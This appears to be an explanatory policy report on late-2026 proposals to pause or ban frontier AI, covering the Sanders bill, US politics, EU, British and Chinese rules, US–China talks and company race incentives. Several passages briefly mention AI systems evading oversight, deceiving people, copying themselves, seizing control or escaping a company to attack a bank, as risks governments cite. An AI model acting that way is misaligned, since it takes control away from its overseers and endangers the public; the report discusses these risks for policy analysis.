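The pause applies to "advanced" AI, which the House bill defines as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The secretary of a new department would adjust the figure each year. A common rule of thumb shows what it means. Training takes roughly six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

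A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach 10²⁵ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twice Sanders's threshold and a fifth of the FRONTIER Act's.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. Models already on sale could remain on sale, but read literally, the rule would also stop a company from retraining one of them to fix a safety flaw. The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has written its rules. A president could therefore prolong it by hiring slowly, or shorten it by filling the posts quickly and issuing minimal rules.

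The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet department advised by a board of scientists. Companies would submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before deploying it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it. The department would work with the State Department towards treaties against superintelligence. Export controls would be another means of preventing it.

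Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as dissolving the company, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

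Both versions are still in committee, the Senate's in Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House's in Oversight and Government Reform. They will expire with this Congress at the start of January. On 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that this has no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he will reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

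### Objections to the ban

Caleb Max, who heads a group that wants business-friendly AI laws, says some executives could claim they have already passed the bill's threshold, which would turn a ban on superintelligence into a ban on AI. He also thinks the penalties are badly defined and probably unconstitutional. The advocacy group ControlAI defends the test of whether a system could overpower the federal government. It likes that Congress would not have to specify in advance how such a system would work.

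That flexibility makes the bill harder to enforce. A court can confirm from computer records that a company trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, so the bill's compute threshold is enforceable, though crude. Its definition of superintelligence describes the real fear but would be very hard to apply before something went wrong. A prosecutor asking for 20 years in prison would have to convince a jury of a prediction, that the model could overthrow a government. The department's reviews might make the definition easier to apply if its tests were good enough, but safety researchers still argue about what such tests can establish.

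Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, praised the urgency of the bill's sponsors but said they overlook other ways to prevent harm, such as independent bodies that verify companies' safety practices. Some allies also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Other advocates endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, although it would halt much of their employers' work.

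The competitiveness objection is that other countries would keep developing AI during an American pause. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek an agreement, but the domestic pause would begin without waiting for one, so during the talks it would slow only developers within US jurisdiction.

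### The administration's case

The White House bases its policy on the belief that AI will decide which country leads the world. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026, using his new name for AI. He added that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". On this view, if the United States held back, a government with no interest in American safety would build powerful AI first. Trump described proposals for international control as a "globalist scheme".

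The second part of the case is economic growth. The administration wants companies to build quickly, under one light national rule instead of fifty state ones. CCIA, a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and nobody independent has confirmed it. Personal appeals are harder to dismiss. When Representative Ansari called for a pause after the midterms, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-powered research might save his life.

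The administration also distrusts companies that ask for rules. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom it would benefit. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company worth a trillion dollars can easily afford a licence that costs millions, while a new company may be shut out of the market. Economists with differing views recognise this pattern.

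Advocates reply that winning the race is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it builds. If nobody can, an American superintelligence is as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. The importance of beating China therefore depends on how likely alignment is to be solved. A large lead also weakens the case against a brief delay, since a country twelve months ahead could stop for six and still be in front. This argument gives little support to Sanders's pause, which has no end date.

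In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to approved customers in China, and by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments. Still, a government that valued its AI lead over China above everything else would be unlikely to license the hardware most useful for closing it. Members of both parties now want restrictions in the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Such a ban would slow Chinese developers but have no direct effect on American ones.

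Representative Ro Khanna would instead address the AI race by seeking an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". On growth, Casar says his bill would leave many AI systems alone, and he expresses hope for medical breakthroughs. That only partly addresses the cancer patient's concern, because the next breakthrough might need one of the models the bill would pause.

The charge of regulatory capture fits licensing reasonably well, but it does not fit a ban, which would hurt the incumbents most. The charge is also weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because the act's threshold exempts nearly every small company. The administration was itself suspicious of the big companies, but it responded by letting six of them regulate themselves.

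### Why majority support has not become federal law

Large majorities of Americans favour binding safety rules, even if they slow development. Political scientists would not have expected this support to produce a law quickly. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) used 1,779 survey questions about federal policies proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened 43% of the time. By that standard, an AI bill that has been pending for a year or two is not unusual.

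Their more famous finding is that, once they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and organised interest groups, the preferences of people on middle incomes had almost no separate effect on policy. Omar Bashir (2015), however, ran the same method on simulated data and found that it could miss average citizens' influence even when that influence was large. The affluent and the middle class also want the same thing most of the time, so their effects are hard to separate. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien looked at the 185 proposals on which the two groups disagreed and found that the rich got their way on 53% and the middle class on 47%.

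The critics are more convincing about who wins, but they don't refute the finding that matters for AI, which is that policymaking is biased against change. That bias can help advocates of caution as well as hinder them. Few voters want a federal law that bars states from regulating AI, and Congress failed to pass one. The committees, filibusters and crowded calendars that hold up Sanders's bill have also protected California's SB 53 from being overridden by such a law.

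Part of the explanation is that voters give AI low priority. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, and more often on issues people paid attention to. In November more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice, but hardly any put AI first, and Republicans who opposed data centres still voted overwhelmingly for their party. A Republican politician who ignores his own voters' wish for regulation may therefore lose few of them. This doesn't explain everything, because he would also lose few votes by regulating AI, and California and New York did act.

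Sanders himself blames money, and told the Senate to stand up to "hundreds of millions of dollars" in campaign contributions and lobbying (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The industry has spent heavily on elections, but it lost 99 to 1 on the issue it cared about most, and lost again in Connecticut. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 lobbying disputes in Washington and found that the better-funded side won only slightly more often. The side defending the existing rules had the larger advantage. The states were defending them in 2025, but on a federal safety law the companies are. Money probably does more to weaken a bill's details than to decide whether it passes, and that effect is harder to see in a roll call.

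Party control explains more. Republicans have held the House, the Senate and the White House since January 2025, and a majority party's leaders can stop a bill by never scheduling it. The White House rejects binding rules on frontier AI, but some Republicans disagree. Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on S. 2938, which would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for federal testing before release and fine them daily for refusing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and has had no floor debate since, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

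After the midterms, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in January. Ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and, if every House member votes, about 31 Republican representatives. A narrow bill on incidents and audits might attract the four Republicans needed to end a filibuster. Nothing suggests that a ban could unite the Democrats, let alone come near the Republican votes needed to override a veto.

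Delay in Congress is another obstacle. Incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Trahan has published a summary of her revised bill but not the full text. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write guidelines for the use of AI agents, but Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore them. The next two years will help show what is blocking legislation. If an audit bill passes both chambers and Trump vetoes it, party control was the main obstacle, but if Democratic committees let it die, lobbying or indifference is the more likely cause.

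### Enacted, pending and defeated

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | In force from October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Disclosure, to the government |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 | Disclosure |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | None; rules out licensing |
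| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary pledge |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending, under revision | Mandatory audit, with emergency suspension |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 | Pending in committee | Mandatory audit before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pending in committee, due to return in 2027 | Licensing, pause and ban |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Mandatory audit |
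| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Struck out by the Senate, July 2025 | None; would have blocked state measures |

None of the enacted measures in the table limits the pace of development. Companies covered by SB 53 spend some time on paperwork. If a company's published framework commits it to stop at a certain danger sign, it could in principle be fined for continuing. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the company chooses which commitments to put in its framework.

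## Governments outside the United States and talks between states

If the filibuster, the presidential veto and super PACs were the main reason why public worry in the United States has not become federal law, governments without these obstacles should have gone further. The European Union has, but it adopted its law two years before the alarm of 2026. Officials in Britain and China now describe loss of control in terms that most advocates would accept, but neither country limits how capable an AI may become, and no international agreement does either.

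### Four summits and their closing statements

Since 2023 governments have met at a series of AI summits, each ending with a text that countries could choose to sign.

| Summit | What the text says about catastrophe | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
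| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Severe risks could follow if a model evaded human oversight, deceived people or copied itself without permission | 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing specific, only a wish for AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing specific, with security treated as a basis for trust | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

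The summit statements grew vaguer as more countries signed, partly because the hosts had different aims. Britain called its meeting to discuss the dangers of frontier models, whereas France wanted investment and India wanted benefits for developing countries. The American position had also changed by the Paris summit, where Vice-President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

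The countries that refused to sign in Paris had different reasons. Britain declined partly because the statement was too weak, complaining that it was unclear about global governance and included too little on national security. The United States signed in New Delhi a year later, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The New Delhi text was unlikely to require much of any country, since both he and the Chinese delegation could accept it.

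The strongest promise in the series came from companies. At Seoul, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. No government gained the power to enforce these thresholds.

As evidence about official attention, the summits support the people who said in 2025 that the advocates were losing. However, one phrase from the Bletchley declaration's warning, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", also appears in the preamble to the EU's AI Act.

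### What the EU requires of frontier models

The AI Act became law in 2024. It treats a "general-purpose" model, one that can do many different tasks, separately from the products built on it. Every developer that offers such a model in Europe must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk. Sanders's bill would use the same threshold for its pause.

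A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that line. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this and lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories promise to decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable and not to proceed above it. They also promise to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't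 sign must show the Commission that it complies with the law in another way.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale into compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

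The EU therefore has a binding rule on the third rung of the ladder, mandatory audit. It also has the power to remove a dangerous model, which governors in both California and New York refused to accept. But the Commission chooses when to examine a model, so nobody has to examine one before its release. The Act also doesn't limit how capable a model can be. Its duties depend on a model reaching the European market, so a company that kept a powerful system for its own researchers would largely escape them. That is a serious gap if the worst danger comes from AI that does AI research inside a company.

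### What the Omnibus delayed

Reports that Europe has "delayed the AI Act" usually refer to its rules on "high-risk" uses, not its rules on frontier models. High-risk uses include software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets a loan or controls a medical device. Because the category depends on how a system is used, it can include a simple program and exclude a frontier model.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's powers over frontier models still began on schedule.

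The delay is a defeat for people worried about biased decisions and a sign that European governments fear falling behind. It is a smaller loss for the advocates of caution, since none of the postponed duties concerned superintelligence.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government repeated the intention in its first King's Speech but has not introduced a bill. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, had joined a campaign by ControlAI to hold the government to the promise. They backed a statement that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". The statement calls for regulation of the most powerful systems but does not specify a ban, and its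 supporters make up less than a tenth of the two Houses of Parliament.

The prime minister has since adopted much of their language. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was near a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a blunter passage, in which the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

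Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four guardrails: humans should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public. The second and third correspond to disclosure and audit on the ladder. The guardrails would be binding only in countries that passed their own laws, because G20 leaders' statements have no legal force.

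The summit's timing is another weakness. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the Manchester summit will be held on 27 and 28 November 2027, a year after the speech. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long, and the institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. Donald Trump, who opposes international rules, will host that meeting.

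At home, the government's latest budget put £500 million towards frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers also intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make hospitals, energy suppliers and data centres strengthen their security and report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those duties would fall on the likely victims of an AI-assisted attack, while AI developers remain free to decline the institute's help. Even so, Britain spends more on the problem than the United States does. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

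Britain has failed to legislate, which suggests that American institutions are not the only obstacle. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass its bills, and no super PAC threatens its MPs. Britain may be holding back because it fears driving away investment or annoying Washington.

### Chinese warnings, targets and rules

Chinese officials have warned about loss of control for years, and Xi Jinping sounds more like the advocates of caution than Trump does, at least in public. In 2024 a national standards committee wrote in its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Xi told Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

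Xi's government is also trying to spread AI as fast as it can. A national plan from 2017 aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi has urged other countries to adopt open-source AI and proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Open release gives poorer countries cheap access to good models, but it also makes human control harder in one respect, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

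China's binding rules on AI are stricter than most, but they mainly control the content AI produces for the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a chatbot or image generator that could influence public opinion. This requirement works much like a licence, but the assessment focuses on forbidden political content, discrimination and similar harms, and the measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory could train a far more capable system without breaking the measures, as long as it kept the system in-house. European law has a similar gap, for different reasons.

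Some Western advocates cite Xi's warnings as proof that Beijing would join a treaty, while sceptics dismiss them as talk. China gives up nothing by issuing these warnings while the United States refuses to negotiate limits. But the Chinese state already requires companies to get approval before release, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities more easily than Washington could. That it has not done so is better evidence of its priorities than the warnings are.

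### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began talks on AI before Trump returned to office. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the next round, in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led an exchange on AI during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

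Days later, when Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The channel would let each government alert the other directly to a serious incident, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, for example, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the United States. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds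 Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Nothing obliges a government to report an incident, and it might prefer to hide an embarrassing accident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military operation, which goes further than the nuclear pledge of 2024. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this agreement in any statement released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The United States, China and Russia did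 publish a joint declaration on nuclear risks on the day Trump and Xi met, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), so the governments were able to put shared commitments in writing.

The United States and China set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). By early December it was unclear whether the meeting had taken place. In a Caixin article on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the talks should move on to what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring them close to what American and European audit rules cover. For now, the two governments have only a voluntary pledge to talk about accidents.

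The American government doesn't intend it to be more than that. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that AI has "some bad elements" but he would not allow anything "to control or stifle" it. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. That policy makes sense for accidents and misuse, but it offers no protection against a system that its makers cannot control.

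### The United Nations

On 23 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his bill, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes the executives as urging the UN to act. The council is one of the few international bodies that can impose binding duties on states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The briefing created no rule, but it gave the warning an unusually prominent audience.

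The UN's standing work on AI is advisory. In 2025 the General Assembly created an annual dialogue among governments and a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI. The panel may not prescribe policy. When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

### What a treaty would have to do

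The Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024 is a binding treaty that commits countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The United States, Britain and the EU have signed it, but it does not restrict the development of superintelligence.

Proposals that would do so range from general limits to detailed drafts. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. Governments had announced no such agreement by early December. Before the Washington summit, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, called for a binding accord between the two powers, with containment rules for self-improving models, audits before release and a joint early-warning system. The incident channel is a modest version of that early-warning system.

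The most detailed draft comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the European threshold and about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The scheme relies on advanced chips being easier to track than software, because very few factories can make them. Better algorithms would gradually let people do more with fewer chips, so the draft also restricts some research. Research would be much harder for inspectors to police, and many scientists would find the restrictions intolerable.

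Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, doubt that states would trust such an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they expect rivals to deter each other instead, because a country that saw a rival nearing dominance could sabotage that rival's data centres. This needs no treaty, but each side must be able to see what the other is building and judge correctly when to strike, since a mistake could start a war.

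Whether a treaty could hold depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose that two countries each value winning the race at 10, losing it at −5, and a world in which both hold back at 3. If anyone races, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe worth −100 to both. If both race, each is equally likely to win. One country's expected result is then:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
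|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | −5 − 95*p* |
| It races | 10 − 110*p* | 2.5 − 102.5*p* |

When *p* is 2%, racing is better whether the other country holds back (7.8 against 3) or races (0.45 against −6.9). Each country would be tempted to cheat even if it trusted the other, so a treaty would need penalties. When *p* is 10%, racing alone is worth −1 and holding back together is still worth 3. Neither country would want to cheat, but each would still race if it thought the other was racing, so inspections that reassured both might be enough. The temptation to cheat on a trusted partner disappears when *p* is a little over 6%, but that threshold depends entirely on the invented values.

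The testing methods that Bessent wants to exchange might therefore matter more than their place on the ladder suggests. Shared evidence that frontier models resist control could raise both governments' estimates of *p*, and reassuring results could lower them. The exchange would not help if the two governments interpreted the same results differently, as researchers often do.

### Binding rules and real limits

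| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Place on the ladder | Limit on capability or pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Signed | Voluntary pledge at most | None |
| Companies' commitments at Seoul | In effect, unenforceable | Voluntary pledge | Only what each company sets for itself |
| EU rules on frontier models | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | Mandatory audit, when the Commission chooses | No ceiling, but the Commission can remove a model from the market |
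| British frontier AI bill | Promised in 2024, not introduced | None | None |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for November 2027 | None yet; aims at disclosure and audit | None |
| China's rules on generative AI | Binding | Licensing of public services, mainly for content | None |
| US–China incident channel | Announced, details unpublished | Voluntary pledge | None |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Oral | Voluntary pledge | None; concerns use |
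| Security Council briefing | Held in September 2026 | None | None |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposal by an advocacy group | Ban on large training runs | A strict ceiling on computing power |

American export controls are one binding policy that does slow the development of frontier AI, because they deny Chinese companies the best chips. But advocates of caution had little to do with the controls, which are meant to keep American companies ahead. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them, including for chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind".

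## What AI companies do under competition

Export controls aside, no government had slowed frontier AI by early December 2026, so any slowing had to come from the companies. Several delayed models or interrupted training that year, while the reward for staying ahead was larger than ever.

### What a lead is worth

Anthropic's accounts show the size of that reward best, because the company had to publish them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the main figures:

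| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in fourteen times as much as a year earlier and came close to covering its costs. Of the $80.7 billion net loss that headlines reported for those six months, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. Investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and the value of what Anthropic owed them rose with the value of the company.

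Anthropic's value rose quickly. Investors valued the company at $61 billion in mid-2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), and at roughly $350 billion by that December, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic prepares for 2026 IPO as AI rivalry intensifies* (2025). The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives a value of $965 billion in May 2026. The share sale on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised this way, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

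Anthropic has also committed to spending $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure, according to the Korea Times. The newspaper says this is due in the coming year, but that would be about 70 times what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, so the figure more likely covers many years. Either way, the company has a strong reason to keep using the computers it has promised to pay for. It is also under pressure from its customers, because two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue and many of the largest can leave at short notice.

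Anthropic's rivals face similar incentives. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. SpaceX, whose AI unit is xAI, listed that month at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta hoped to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, but also that AI stocks fell worldwide as investors began to doubt that data centres would pay for themselves. If funding ran short, development would slow for reasons unrelated to the advocates of caution.

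New models arrive within weeks of each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 48 days later, on 9 November, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI took 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but it developed several numbered versions in between. Companies can make more than one product from the same underlying model, so the pace of releases overstates how often they train a new one from scratch.

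### A race between two companies

In an invented example of this pressure, two companies, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to pace themselves or race, and each scores the result by how good it would be for itself.

| | Birch paces | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder paces | 3 each | 1 for Alder, 4 for Birch |
| Alder races | 4 for Alder, 1 for Birch | 2 each |

If Birch paces, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better for Alder either way, and the same reasoning applies to Birch. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. As in the treaty example when catastrophe seemed unlikely, a promise to pace would not help without an enforced penalty.

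Now suppose both companies come to fear that whichever one races alone will lose control of its own model. The lone racer's score falls from 4 to 2.5, and the other scores stay the same. If Birch paces, Alder now does better by pacing too, because it scores 3 instead of 2.5. If Birch races, Alder still does better by racing. Pacing is now stable if each company trusts the other to pace, but racing is still stable if neither does.

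The amount of trust required is easy to work out. Let *q* be the probability, in Alder's judgment, that Birch will pace:

- Alder's expected score from pacing: 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*
- Alder's expected score from racing: 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 0.5*q*

Pacing is better when *q* is above two-thirds, which is harder to reach with more competitors. If Alder had four rivals, each 90% likely to pace independently of the others, the chance that all four would pace would be about 66%, just short of the threshold. Greater fear lowers the threshold. If the companies also worried about racing together, so that this outcome was worth 1.5 instead of 2, an even chance that Birch would pace would be enough.

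The companies' statements mostly fit the second case. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI complains of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which is a problem of trust. But a company in the first case would say much the same, since it gains most when its rivals slow down and it doesn't.

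Letting others check is better evidence, because it would be pointless in the first case, where Birch would race even if it knew for certain that Alder was pacing. OpenAI has published internal measurements that help its competitors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let in outside evaluators.

Neither version explains why a company would slow down while its rivals race, when doing so gets the lowest score in the table. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers an answer he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that slows down alone scores more than 1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,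 likes the mechanism but points out that Anthropic's progress also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. He adds that a candidate may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for the job.

The companies can't simply sign a contract to coordinate their pace, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei thinks some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that companies could start building confidence without an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

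### The dropped pledge and the pauses

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). In terms of the example, Anthropic declined to commit in advance to the score of 1.

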